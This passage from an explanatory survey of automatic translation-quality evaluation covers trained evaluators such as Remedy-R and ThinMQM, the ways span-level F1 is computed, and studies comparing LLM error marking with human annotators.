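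- If the model ranked the two translations differently from the human annotators, the reward was 0.
- If it ranked them correctly, the reward was 1 minus a penalty that grew with the distance between its scores and the human ones.

If the human scores are 90 and 40, answering 88 and 42 earns almost the full reward, 100 and 99 earns less, and 60 and 65 earns nothing. The penalty discourages the model from giving every translation nearly the same score. After training, Remedy-R can also judge a single translation, with or without a reference.

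Remedy-R was trained on about 60,000 pairs of translations from WMT's 2020 MQM data, in English–German and Chinese–English. It wasn't trained on the error marks themselves, but the human scores came from those marks, so the method still relies on professional error annotation. The reward also doesn't check whether the analysis is true. Tan and colleagues tried adding a penalty for poor explanations, but it barely changed the accuracy of the scores, and they left it out of the main models.

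On WMT's 2022 data, the largest Remedy-R model, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with human judgments slightly better than GPT-4 did when prompted for a score. Qwen2.5 models also improved their own translations more with Remedy-R's comments than without them, by about one point on xCOMET's 100-point scale. But Remedy-R mentions errors in running text, so software that needs spans and severities would have to extract them.

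### What long reasoning adds and costs

Remedy-R writes a short analysis before its score, while reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 can write thousands of words first. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, using the GEMBA-MQM method with DeepSeek-R1, QwQ 32B and two smaller models. Reasoning models did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts in nearly half of the comparisons where a counterpart existed. They also marked errors in translations that human annotators considered error-free. The amount of reasoning was only weakly related to how hard a translation was to judge, and QwQ wrote the longest reasoning but was not the most accurate.

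Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned QwQ and the two smaller models to reason more like an MQM annotator. They converted about 12,000 human annotations into short reasoning texts that list the errors and calculate the score from them. The resulting ThinMQM models generated about one thirty-fifth as much text. QwQ's time to evaluate 1,000 English–German translations fell from 12 minutes to 40 seconds on four data-center graphics processors. Its average agreement with human judgments rose from 68.3 to 72.2, compared with 71.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smallest model improved the most, from 61.1 to 69.8.

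These results show that the models didn't need much of their original reasoning to score translations well, but not that less reasoning is better in itself, because the training also taught them how human annotators mark and grade errors. Zhan and colleagues measured agreement on scores, however, and reasoning may help more with finding the exact words that are wrong, as Yeom and colleagues' results with o3 suggest. The shorter reasoning also gives an editor less information, because ThinMQM had no human rationales to learn from.

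### Cost, privacy, data and unfamiliar texts

| Model | Input besides the translation | Learned from | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | Source, reference or both | Human ratings, MQM marks and artificial errors | Score, spans, severities |
| GemSpanEval | Source, optional reference | MQM marks | Spans, severities, categories |
| CompactQE | Source | No additional training | Error list, corrections, score |
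| InstructScore | Reference | GPT-4's errors and explanations | Error list with rationales, score |
| xTower | Source and error spans | GPT-4's explanations of xCOMET's spans | Rationales, corrected translation |
| Remedy-R | Source, optional reference | Human scores | Written analysis, score |
| ThinMQM | Source or reference, depending on model size | MQM marks, rewritten as reasoning | Short reasoning with errors, score |

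All of these are open models that an organization can run itself. Guttmann and colleagues point out that companies with strict security rules often can't send confidential text to an outside provider. A hospital could check patient letters with xCOMET or CompactQE without the letters leaving its network. InstructScore and xTower needed GPT-4 only to create training data, so their users don't have to send any text to GPT-4. Phrase's evaluator does require sending text to an outside provider, because it uses a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini that runs on the provider's servers.

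Running a model locally also replaces a fee per segment with the cost of hardware. xCOMET is relatively cheap to run because it labels the text without generating any. Training need not be expensive either. Remedy-R took 10 to 27 hours to train on four to eight data-center processors, depending on its size. Professional annotation is harder to get. Juraska and colleagues list only seven language pairs with MQM data from WMT, and six of them include English. Wang and colleagues propose using an LLM to generate MQM-style annotations for training metrics. This could extend training to more languages, but the resulting metrics could also learn the LLM's mistakes.

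Trained models don't always work well in languages outside their training data. ThinMQM was trained on English–German and Chinese–English data. On Hindi–Chinese, its 32-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.57 with human scores for individual segments, compared with 0.48 for xCOMET. The two smaller versions did about as well as xCOMET. xTower was less robust. When Tan and colleagues used it to correct translations by the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested, xCOMET scores rose for Russian and Ukrainian but fell from 78.0 to 66.7 for Japanese and from 53.4 to 45.5 for Hindi. Remedy-R improved translations in all four languages, although it was trained on only two language pairs.

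How InstructScore compares with other metrics also depends on the type of text. Xu and colleagues found that metrics trained on human ratings clearly beat InstructScore on news, which made up much of those metrics' training data. InstructScore was about as good as they were on e-commerce, conversation and social media texts.

Trained models can also fail on input that a person would reject immediately. Tan and colleagues gave several evaluators exact copies of the source text as translations. xCOMET gave these copies an average of 82 out of 100, even though it had a reference. Remedy-R's 32-billion-parameter version gave them less than 3, but the 7-billion-parameter version gave them 77 with a reference and 90 without one. An organization that chooses a small model to save money should test it on untranslated and empty output, or catch such cases with separate software.

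## How agreement between two sets of error spans is measured

Two lists of errors are harder to compare than two scores for a segment, which can be subtracted. Suppose one annotator marks "two tablets daily" as a single error in the tablet sentence, and another marks "two" and "daily" separately. Both have found the wrong dose, but their lists have different lengths and no span in common. Precision, recall and F1 all depend on how many marks match, so a researcher has to decide whether "two" matches "two tablets daily", and whether it deserves full or partial credit. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) shows that such decisions can greatly affect the results, with one evaluator ranking last of 13 under some measures and first under others.

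### Four measures on one example

Perrella and colleagues illustrate the measures with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps". Suppose the gold annotation of this translation marks one error, "brown fox", and an evaluator marks "fox" and "jumps". The gold span has 9 characters, including the space, and the evaluator's spans have 3 and 5.

Exact match counts a marked span as correct only if it starts and ends at the same characters as a gold span. Precision is the fraction of marked spans that match a gold span, recall is the fraction of gold spans that are matched, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

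Since "fox" is not the same span as "brown fox", there are no matches and F1 is 0.

Any-overlap matching uses the same formulas but counts two spans as a match if they share at least one character, though researchers can set a higher minimum. Now "fox" matches "brown fox", but "jumps" still matches nothing, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/1 and F1 is 0.67.

Perrella and colleagues recommend a measure between these two, "match with partial overlap and partial credit", or MPP. Two spans still need only one character in common, but the credit depends on how much of each span the other covers:

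pair precision = shared characters / length of the marked span

pair recall = shared characters / length of the gold span

precision = sum of the pair precisions / number of marked spans

recall = sum of the pair recalls / number of gold spans

For the mark "fox" and the gold span "brown fox", pair precision is 3/3 characters and pair recall is 3/9. Dividing pair precision by the two marks gives a precision of 1/2, and dividing pair recall by the one gold span gives a recall of 1/3, so F1 is 0.40.

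WMT's 2025 error-marking task, which Lavie and colleagues describe, counted characters instead of spans:

precision = shared characters / all marked characters

recall = shared characters / all gold characters

That gives 3/8 and 3/9, and an F1 of 0.35. A character covered by several marks counts once for each mark. WMT gave half credit for a character marked with the wrong severity. If "brown fox" is a major error and the evaluator marks "fox" as minor, the 3 shared characters count as 1.5 and F1 drops to 0.18. Researchers still use this measure, for example in *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026).

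| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any overlap | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| MPP | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Character count (without severity) | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

MPP and the character count give similar results here, but they differ when some errors are much longer than others. Suppose a translation has an awkward clause of 60 characters and a wrong digit in a dose. By character count, an evaluator that marks only the clause has a recall of 60/61, or 0.98, while one that marks only the digit has a recall of 0.02, although it found the more dangerous error. Under MPP, both have a recall of 0.50. This is Perrella and colleagues' main objection to counting characters. In MQM and ESA, each span stands for one error, and the error's severity does not depend on the span's length.

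### Pairing spans, and segments without errors

As Perrella and colleagues define them, exact match, any overlap and MPP all use one-to-one matching, so each mark can match at most one gold span and vice versa. Where several pairings are possible, software chooses the one with the highest F1, so that the choice of pairing doesn't lower an evaluator's score. The character count doesn't use pairing.

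Suppose the gold errors are "The", "quick" and "fox", and the evaluator marks "The quick" and "fox". Counted by character, F1 is 0.96, because the evaluator marks all 11 gold characters and only one extra, the space. Under MPP, "The quick" can match only one gold span. The best match is "quick", which leaves "The" as a missed error and lowers F1 to 0.72.

One-to-one matching suits MQM because the MQM score depends on the number of errors. Without it, an evaluator could mark each of the 11 gold characters as a separate error and get a perfect F1. If all the errors were major, the evaluator's list would give a penalty of 55 points instead of 15.

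However, one-to-one matching can also be harsh. If the gold annotation has "two tablets daily" and an evaluator marks "two" and "daily", MPP matches "daily" and treats "two" as a false alarm. This gives an F1 of 0.37, whereas counting characters gives 0.64. An editor would probably consider both marks correct. Perrella and colleagues accept that the better approach depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

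Segments without marked errors need a special rule, because the formulas would otherwise divide by zero. Perrella and colleagues set precision to 1 if the evaluator marks nothing and recall to 1 if the gold annotation is empty. For an error-free segment, an evaluator therefore gets an F1 of 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks even one minor error.

The effect of this rule depends on how researchers combine the segments. In macro-averaging, they calculate F1 for each segment and take the average. In micro-averaging, they pool the spans from all segments and calculate F1 once. In WMT's 2024 English–Spanish data, human annotators found no errors in 77% of the translations. A program that marks nothing would have a macro-averaged F1 of 0.77 on that data, but a micro-averaged F1 of 0, since it finds none of the errors.

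### Testing the measures with deliberately bad evaluators

Nobody knows the true ranking of evaluators, so researchers can't check a measure by seeing whether it produces the right one. Perrella and colleagues instead made evaluators worse on purpose and checked whether F1 fell. They started with the error spans that four prompted LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss 120B) marked on MQM test sets from 2022 to 2024.

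In one experiment, Perrella and colleagues lengthened every mark by adding characters on both sides. The marks then located the errors less precisely, so a sound measure should give a lower F1, as MPP did. With exact match, F1 dropped almost to zero after a few extra characters. They consider this too strict, since human annotators often disagree about where an error begins and ends. With any-overlap matching, F1 went up, because a longer mark is more likely to touch a gold span.

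Any-overlap matching can therefore favour an evaluator that marks too much, even if nobody is trying to exploit the measure. For example, it would tend to inflate the scores of the PaLM-2 models in the AutoMQM study, because they mark long spans. In the extreme case, a single mark covering all of "The quick brown fox jumps" gets a perfect F1 against the gold span "brown fox".

MPP reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The same whole-sentence mark gets an F1 of 0.53 under MPP, higher than the 0.40 for "fox" and "jumps". Marking everything in a 400-character paragraph would get only 0.04, so the problem matters mostly for short segments or where the gold spans cover much of the text.

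In the other experiment, Perrella and colleagues deleted marks at random, so that the evaluators found fewer errors. Micro-averaged F1 fell as more marks disappeared, as it should. Macro-averaged F1 rose, because some deletions removed the only mark on an error-free segment and turned its score from 0 to 1. They then deleted the mark in every segment where the evaluator had found only one error. This raised macro-averaged F1 further, while micro-averaged F1 stayed close to its level under random deletion.

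Perrella and colleagues recommend MPP with micro-averaging because of these results. They ran both experiments with exact match, any overlap and MPP, but not with WMT's character count. Their argument against the character count is the one about span length, which seems convincing for MQM and ESA data but isn't an experimental result.

### How much the ranking changes

Perrella and colleagues then ranked 13 evaluators on WMT's 2025 MQM data, which covers English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. These are the ranks of four of them:

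| Evaluator | Exact match, micro | Any overlap, micro | MPP, micro | Character count, micro | MPP, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Tagged Span Annotation, secondary version | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| xCOMET, smaller version | 12 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| Phrase's fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

Phrase's model moves from last to first when F1 is macro-averaged instead of micro-averaged. It marks very little, so it gets full credit for many error-free segments but misses most errors elsewhere. Its micro-averaged recall under MPP is 6%. An organization that chose its evaluator by macro-averaged F1 could end up with one that misses nearly all errors.

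The prompt in Tagged Span Annotation tells the model to mark only the smallest wrong piece of text. These short spans help it rank first under exact match but hurt it under character-by-character scoring, where it ranks 12th.

The official WMT results for 2025 also depend on how scores are averaged. Across all 16 language pairs, Lavie and colleagues report a micro-averaged F1 of 13.5 for GemSpanEval and 11.6 for the primary version of Tagged Span Annotation, on a scale from 0 to 100. With macro-averaging, Tagged Span Annotation scores 30.3 and GemSpanEval 13.5. Lavie and colleagues suggest that a few heavily weighted segments or language pairs lower Tagged Span Annotation's micro-average. In English–Egyptian Arabic, for example, annotators marked many entire segments as errors because the translation was in the wrong dialect. One such segment can outweigh dozens of wrong words elsewhere when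 errors are counted by character.

The micro-averaged table in these official results most likely has precision and recall swapped. For the two MQM language pairs, Lavie and colleagues give the primary version of Tagged Span Annotation an average precision of 7 and recall of 34, while Perrella and colleagues give the same submission a precision of 35 and recall of 10. Perrella and colleagues use a different measure, but that hardly explains the reversal, and the prompt was meant to achieve high precision. A swap wouldn't change F1, but it could lead an editor who wants high recall to pick the wrong evaluator.

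F1 values from different papers are often not comparable because the papers calculate F1 differently or don't fully describe how they calculate it. According to Perrella and colleagues, Guerreiro and colleagues tested xCOMET with an earlier version of WMT's character count, while Fernandes and colleagues counted words for AutoMQM. Kasner and colleagues used a measure close to MPP but did not state how they averaged it.

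### How much boundaries should matter

In their study of prompted evaluators, Popov and colleagues kept any-overlap matching with micro-averaging as their main measure instead of adopting MPP, because they mainly wanted to know whether an evaluator had found an error, not whether it had marked exactly the same words. They also calculated MPP for the same annotations, which shows how much the choice of measure affects the results.

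Switching from any overlap to MPP lowered a human expert's precision by 5.7 points and the precision of three LLM evaluators by 14.3 to 19.5 points. The expert's recall fell by 4.9 points and the models' by only about 2. The models' marks evidently tended to cover most of the gold span and extend past it.

The choice of matching method changed the ranking. With any-overlap matching, evaluators based on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had F1 scores of 47.3 and 47.9, compared with 45.5 for the human expert. Under MPP, the models scored 36.8 and 39.6, and the expert scored about 40. A claim that a model marks errors as well as a person may therefore depend on how the researchers treat span boundaries.

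Popov and colleagues also tried a method that ignores span boundaries, in which GPT-5.4 received both lists and matched the marks that described the same error. With this method, the human expert had an F1 of 53.1, and the three LLM evaluators had between 51.7 and 54.1. The method probably comes closest to measuring what an editor cares about, but GPT-5.4 was also one of the evaluators under test and might have been biased towards marks like its own. Popov and colleagues use the result only as supporting evidence.

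*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* uses yet another rule, the overlap coefficient:

overlap coefficient = shared characters / length of the shorter span

In one of its examples, a human's span has 60 characters, the other span has 40, and they share 34. The coefficient is 34/40, or 0.85, which counts as a match. This test is stricter than requiring a single shared character. However, the coefficient is always 1 when one span lies inside the other, so a span that covers a whole paragraph matches any error in it.

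The best matching rule depends on how the marked spans will be used. An editor who reads the whole sentence anyway is hardly affected if a highlight is a few words too long, but software that deletes or rewrites the marked words could damage correct text. Researchers who prefer any-overlap matching should at least report how long the evaluator's spans are, so readers can see whether marking too much text raises its score.

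### The measure for WMT's 2026 task

For its 2026 error-marking task, WMT chose MPP with micro-averaging and added severity. A minor error has a weight of 0.25 and a major error a weight of 1:

precision = sum of (weight × pair precision) / sum of the weights of all marked spans

recall = sum of (weight × pair recall) / sum of the weights of all gold spans

If the evaluator and the gold annotation disagree about an error's severity, the pair gets less credit.

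Suppose "brown fox" is a major error, and the evaluator marks "fox" as major and "jumps" as minor. Precision is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80, recall is 0.33, and F1 is 0.47. If the evaluator marks "jumps" as major too, precision falls to 0.50 and F1 to 0.40, the same as under ordinary MPP. If it marks "fox" as minor and "jumps" as major, F1 can't exceed 0.25.

The 2025 measure gave half credit for a wrong severity but penalized a false minor error as much as a false major one of the same length. The new measure penalizes false minor errors less, which makes sense if the marks are meant to warn of serious problems. It also gives an evaluator little credit for finding minor errors. Almaghout and colleagues argue that as translation systems improve, minor errors increasingly decide which of two good systems is better. A developer comparing such systems should therefore look at the results for minor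 errors separately.

WMT plans to use the best one-to-one matching. If that takes too much computation, it may use a greedy method, which picks one pair at a time and can miss the best overall combination.

The submission form has one omission field per translation. The evaluator enters "minor", "major" or nothing in it, and does not specify what is missing or where it belongs.

### What no span measure captures

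None of these measures checks the error category. An evaluator could mark "two tablets daily" as a punctuation error and still get full credit for the span. Agreement drops sharply, even between people, when researchers also require the categories to match. On WMT's 2023 data, Almaghout and colleagues found an F1 of 0.51 between human annotators for any overlapping spans. When both annotators also had to choose the same category, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.19 for awkward phrasing. A low F1 with matching categories doesn't show whether the annotators marked different places or gave the same place different labels.

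The measures also do not take the evaluator's explanation into account. If an evaluator correctly marks a mistranslated dose but wrongly states that the source prescribes three tablets a day, its F1 is the same as with a correct explanation.

Finally, when an evaluator marks a real error that the annotator missed, it counts as a false alarm. In the RATE study, Popov and colleagues found that RATE annotations covered 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotations covered only 21% of the RATE errors. If the RATE linguists were scored against WMT's annotations, they would have a recall of 0.90 but a precision of 0.21, for an F1 of about 0.34. Most of the errors they marked would count as false alarms, although they were the more careful group.

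The scores of LLM evaluators also depend on how thorough the gold annotation is. Perrella and colleagues rescored submissions to WMT 2025 and found an average precision of 21.6% against MQM annotations and 10.2% against ESA annotations. They suggest that the difference may be because ESA annotators mark fewer errors, although the two datasets also cover different languages. When the gold annotation misses errors, someone has to check the evaluator's extra marks or annotate the test translations more thoroughly, because a better formula can't correct for the missing errors.

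## How closely the marked errors match human annotation

Recent comparisons of LLM evaluators with human annotators seem to contradict each other. Lavie and colleagues found that evaluators submitted to WMT's 2025 error-marking task matched human annotation far less closely than a second human annotator did. Popov and colleagues, who studied prompted evaluators at the Russian technology company Yandex, found that GPT-5.4 agreed with expert linguists slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. Two other studies fall in between. Perrella and colleagues found that people clearly outperformed the evaluators on English–German but not always on Chinese, and Almaghout and colleagues found large differences between language pairs and annotation schemes.

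All four groups scored the models and a second human annotator against the same gold annotation. The second annotator's F1 shows how much agreement to expect from a competent person. It isn't an upper limit, because a model could be more thorough than either annotator.

| Study | Gold annotation | Measure | Best single model (F1) | Another human (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavie and colleagues | WMT 2025 ESA, 14 language pairs | Character count | 13.0 (GemSpanEval) | 40.0 |
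| Perrella and colleagues | WMT 2023 MQM, English–German | MPP | 32.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 36.7 and 38.2 |
| Perrella and colleagues | WMT 2023 MQM, Chinese–English | MPP | 40.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 39.8 and 42.1 |
| Almaghout and colleagues | Apple's MQM, 70 language pairs | Any overlap | 33 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 36 |
| Almaghout and colleagues | WMT 2025 ESA, 14 language pairs | Any overlap | 31 (three models) | 45 |
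| Popov and colleagues | RATE, English–Russian | Any overlap | 48.7 (GPT-5.4) | 45.5 |

All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100. The measures differ between rows, so the table is useful for comparing a model with a human in the same row, but not for comparing one row with another.

### The human score at WMT 2025

On the 14 language pairs that were annotated twice, the second round of human annotation has an average F1 score of 40.0, and GemSpanEval, the best submission, averages 13.0. Lavie and colleagues report a human average of 47.5, against 9.1, 11.6 and 13.5 for the three teams' main submissions. Almaghout and colleagues cite this as 47% against 9–13%. The submissions' averages match their scores for the individual language pairs, but the human average is 47.5 only if English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, which had no second annotation, are counted as perfect agreement.

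The average F1 between humans, 40.0, depends heavily on four unusual language pairs. It was 93 for English–Maasai, 78 for English–Egyptian Arabic, 60 for English–Serbian and 57 for English–Bhojpuri. Many of these translations were hallucinated or in the wrong language, dialect or script, so annotators often marked whole segments, and two annotators who both do this agree on every character. On the remaining ten pairs, the human average is 27.1, compared with 11.1 for Tagged Span Annotation and 10.1 for GemSpanEval. This gap is still large, but it is less than half the gap in the published averages. On English–Japanese it almost disappears, with 12.0 for the human and 10.1 for Tagged Span Annotation.

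Perrella and colleagues also point out that the same person may have annotated a translation both times. If so, the two annotations probably agreed more than those of two different people would have, which would make the human scores too high.

### English–German and Chinese

To avoid this problem, Perrella and colleagues used older MQM data in which three different people had annotated every translation. They took one set of annotations as gold and scored the other two sets alongside four LLMs, which had neither demonstrations nor reference translations. Each set combines the work of several annotators. These are the F1 scores under MPP with micro-averaging:

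| | English–German 2022 | English–Chinese 2022 | English–German 2023 | Chinese–English 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 43.6 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 39.8 |
| Human 2 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 26.5 | 32.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.4 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 39.8 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 27.9 | 35.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 34.0 |

On English–German, both human annotators scored higher than every model, by at least 10 points in 2022 and at least 4 in 2023. On the two Chinese tests, the best models matched the humans. Qwen3 did so on English–Chinese with about the same score as on English–German, because the humans agreed with each other much less. On Chinese–English, the humans agreed about as well as on English–German, but the models scored higher than they had on English–German.

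A model and a human with similar F1 scores can also differ in precision and recall. On Chinese–English, 49% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks counted as correct, compared with 40% of the first human's, but its recall was 34%, compared with 39% for the human. An editor who relied on Claude would see fewer false alarms but miss more errors than one who relied on the human.

These results are less favourable to the models than earlier results on scoring translations. Perrella and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Proietti and colleagues, which used the same data and found that automatic evaluators consistently matched or beat humans at scoring. One likely reason for the difference is that an MQM score doesn't depend on where the errors are.

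The models may also have seen these public annotations in training, a risk that Almaghout and colleagues mention for WMT's 2023 data.

### Agreement across 70 language pairs

Almaghout and colleagues also built a test set that has never been public. It consists of web texts several paragraphs long, translated by people and by various systems. Of the 70 language pairs, 19 are from English, 19 are into English, and 32 don't involve English. Two annotators independently marked each translation under MQM. The researchers then prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B with instructions adapted from the annotators' guidelines. They used no demonstrations because adding them did not improve agreement.

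Two human annotators had an any-overlap F1 of 36 on this test set. Gemini scored 33, and the other models scored between 23 and 28. On WMT's 2023 MQM data, humans scored 51 and the models between 39 and 44. On WMT's 2025 ESA data, humans scored 45 and every model scored 30 or 31.

The models compared better on scores. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Many researchers treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. This is how often each model's MQM scores agreed with human scores significantly better or worse than human scores agreed with each other:

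| Model | Better than human agreement | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 pairs | 38 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 34 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 42 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 12 | 55 |

Of Gemini's 25 wins, 20 came from language pairs without English, where the two human annotators agreed least. Almaghout and colleagues caution against concluding that a model can replace people on those pairs, since an unreliable standard is easy to beat. Agreement was below 0.667 on nearly all pairs, for humans as well as models.

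They attribute the low agreement on pairs without English partly to a lack of resources for these languages. However, all 32 pairs combine widely used languages, such as German with Japanese or Portuguese with Chinese, so a shortage of people qualified to judge those combinations seems a more likely cause.

Disagreement with a model can also reveal bad human annotations. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, agreement between the two rounds of human annotation was close to zero or negative, and Gemini agreed much more with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues take this as a sign that one round has problems and suggest using models to find such cases. Someone still has to check which round is wrong, since a model could make the same mistakes as the annotators it agrees with.

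### English–Russian, with expert annotators

Popov and colleagues used more careful human annotation than the other groups. They selected 300 difficult English passages from WMT's 2024 and 2025 data, with two Russian translations of each. Three professional linguists annotated every translation under RATE. The researchers treated two of these annotations as gold, scored the third against each, and averaged the results.

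They also recruited assessors, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but no training in translation. The models received a short task description and two demonstrations, and answered in a single call. This table gives precision, recall and F1 with any-overlap matching, along with the number of errors marked per segment, leaving out the most trivial ones:

| Annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 | Errors per segment |
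|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 44.3 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 5.3 |
| Assessor who saw both translations | 47.1 | 39.3 | 42.8 | – |
| Assessor who saw one translation | 46.4 | 31.8 | 37.7 | – |
| WMT's ESA annotator | 61.9 | 12.3 | 20.6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 45.0 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9 | 47.8 | 47.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 235B | 39.4 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 4.9 |
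| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.4 | 41.8 | 24.6 | 12.0 |

GPT-5.4's lead over the expert disappears under MPP, as do those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes in precision and recall that Popov and colleagues report imply an F1 of about 34.8 for GPT-5.4 and 40.2 for the expert. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to find about as many of the errors that experts marked as another expert does, but it marks their boundaries less precisely.

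Popov and colleagues also tested whether the errors each model listed led to the right choice between two translations of the same passage. GPT-5.4, the best model at marking errors, agreed with the experts in 67.0% of cases, compared with 74.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.3% for another expert.

DeepSeek-V3.2 over-marked heavily, listing 12.0 errors per segment where an expert listed 5.3, and 6.1 major errors where an expert listed 1.0. Despite the extra marks, its recall was lower than the expert's. About five out of six of its marks matched nothing the experts had marked. Grok-4 over-marked less, with 7.0 errors per segment and a precision of 36%.

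### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the gold annotation. Suppose a careful annotator marks eight errors in a translation, and an evaluator marks ten spans, four of which match. Precision is 0.40, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.44. Now suppose a hurried annotator marks only the three most obvious errors, and the evaluator's same ten spans match two of them. Two spans that were correct now count as false alarms because the annotator missed those errors, so precision falls to 0.20. Recall rises to 0.67 and F1 falls to 0.31.

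The results for WMT 2025 fit this pattern. Perrella and colleagues found that the evaluators' average precision on the ESA data was less than half that on the MQM data, but their recall was higher (20.6% compared with 17.0%). GemSpanEval also had lower precision on the ESA data than on the MQM data (5.9% compared with 16.6%) and higher recall (33.5% compared with 25.3%). Perrella and colleagues counted about 2.2 errors per segment in the MQM data and about 1.3 in the ESA data.

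Those two datasets cover different languages, but in the English–Russian data everyone annotated the same translations. 62% of the errors marked by WMT's ESA annotators matched an expert's mark, but those annotators found only about an eighth of the errors in the expert annotation. The experts took a median of 14 minutes per segment, the assessors took 5 minutes, and WMT's annotators took about 68 seconds.

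Popov and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 with the same prompt on other public data:

| Gold annotation | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of another human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATE, English–Russian | 46.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 45.5 |
| MQM, Chinese–English | 49.5 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| MQM, English–German | 37.1 | 41.5 | 39.2 | 35.7 |
| ESA, Czech–German | 22.1 | 39.6 | 28.3 | 27.2 |
| ESA, English–Italian | 11.6 | 60.1 | 19.4 | 22.6 |
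| ESA, English–Chinese | 10.7 | 61.5 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

Precision drops from almost 50% to about 11% with the same model and prompt. The human scores fall too, so a low F1 on ESA data is of little use for judging a model without a human score to compare it with.

The English–German result also conflicts with that of Perrella and colleagues. Both groups used WMT's 2023 MQM data, but Popov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 beat the human by 3.5 points, whereas Perrella and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 trailed both humans. The models were different, and Popov and colleagues used a sample of 450 translations. Their any-overlap matching probably matters as well, since it gives full credit for the overlong spans that erased GPT-5.4's lead on English–Russian.

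The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. On English–Russian, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 31.3 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt from 2023, more than 17 points below its result with the new prompt. With the new prompt, the older GPT-4.1 reached 48.5, almost the same as GPT-5.4. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 results therefore should not be attributed to better models alone.

Much of the new prompt's advantage came from its two demonstrations, which a group of linguists had annotated together, settling their disagreements. GPT-5.2's F1 was 39.3 with no demonstrations and fell to 37.0 with demonstrations based on WMT's ESA annotations.

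Adding the better demonstrations to the short task description raised F1 by 9 to 12 points on English–Russian for the three models that Popov and colleagues tested with and without them, but it helped far less on other data. For GPT-5.4, the gain was 2.3 points on Chinese–English and 0.3 on English–German, and F1 fell on all three ESA datasets. The demonstrations probably teach a model to mark as many errors as the RATE linguists do, which helps only if the gold annotation is equally detailed. Part of GPT-5.4's success on English–Russian may therefore come from learning the habits of the people who supplied the gold annotation. Learning those habits is useful for a company that wants its evaluator to follow house standards, but it makes the English–Russian result weaker evidence of a general ability to find errors.

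Results also vary with the type of text. Almaghout and colleagues compared ESA scores on WMT's 2025 data and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human annotators significantly better than the annotators agreed with each other on 4 of 12 language pairs for literary texts, but on only 1 of 14 for news. Such comparisons can be misleading if other things change along with the text type. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues point out that earlier studies of unfamiliar domains also varied the translation systems, annotators or evaluation conditions. To separate these effects, they collected 18,800 human error-span annotations across domains.

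### Major and minor errors

Almaghout and colleagues also calculated F1 separately for each severity, counting a match only if both annotators had chosen that severity:

| Test data | Humans, major | Models, major | Humans, minor | Models, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023 MQM | 45 | 31–43 | 33 | 12–17 |
| Apple's MQM, 70 pairs | 20 | 10–24 | 27 | 15–19 |
| WMT 2025 ESA | 32 | 21–22 | 23 | 12–16 |

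On the 2023 data, three of the four models came within 4 points of human agreement on major errors, but none reached much more than half the human level on minor errors. On the 70 pairs, Gemini agreed with humans on major errors more than the humans agreed with each other. Human agreement on these pairs was worryingly low, with two professionals often disagreeing about which passages of the same long text contained a serious error.

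An evaluator can also find an error but misjudge how serious it is. Popov and colleagues looked at the errors that the gold annotators had graded 4 or 5 on RATE's five-point scale, which count as major. They first calculated what share of these an evaluator had marked at all, then what share it had marked with a grade of at least 3:

| Evaluator | Major errors marked | Marked with grade 3 or higher |
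|---|---|---|
| Expert | 65.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8% | 56.8% |

The expert and the models graded roughly a sixth to a fifth of the major errors they found at only 1 or 2. In the tablet example, an evaluator might mark "two tablets daily" but call it a minor wording problem. If a hospital's software showed only errors graded 3 or higher, staff would not see the warning.

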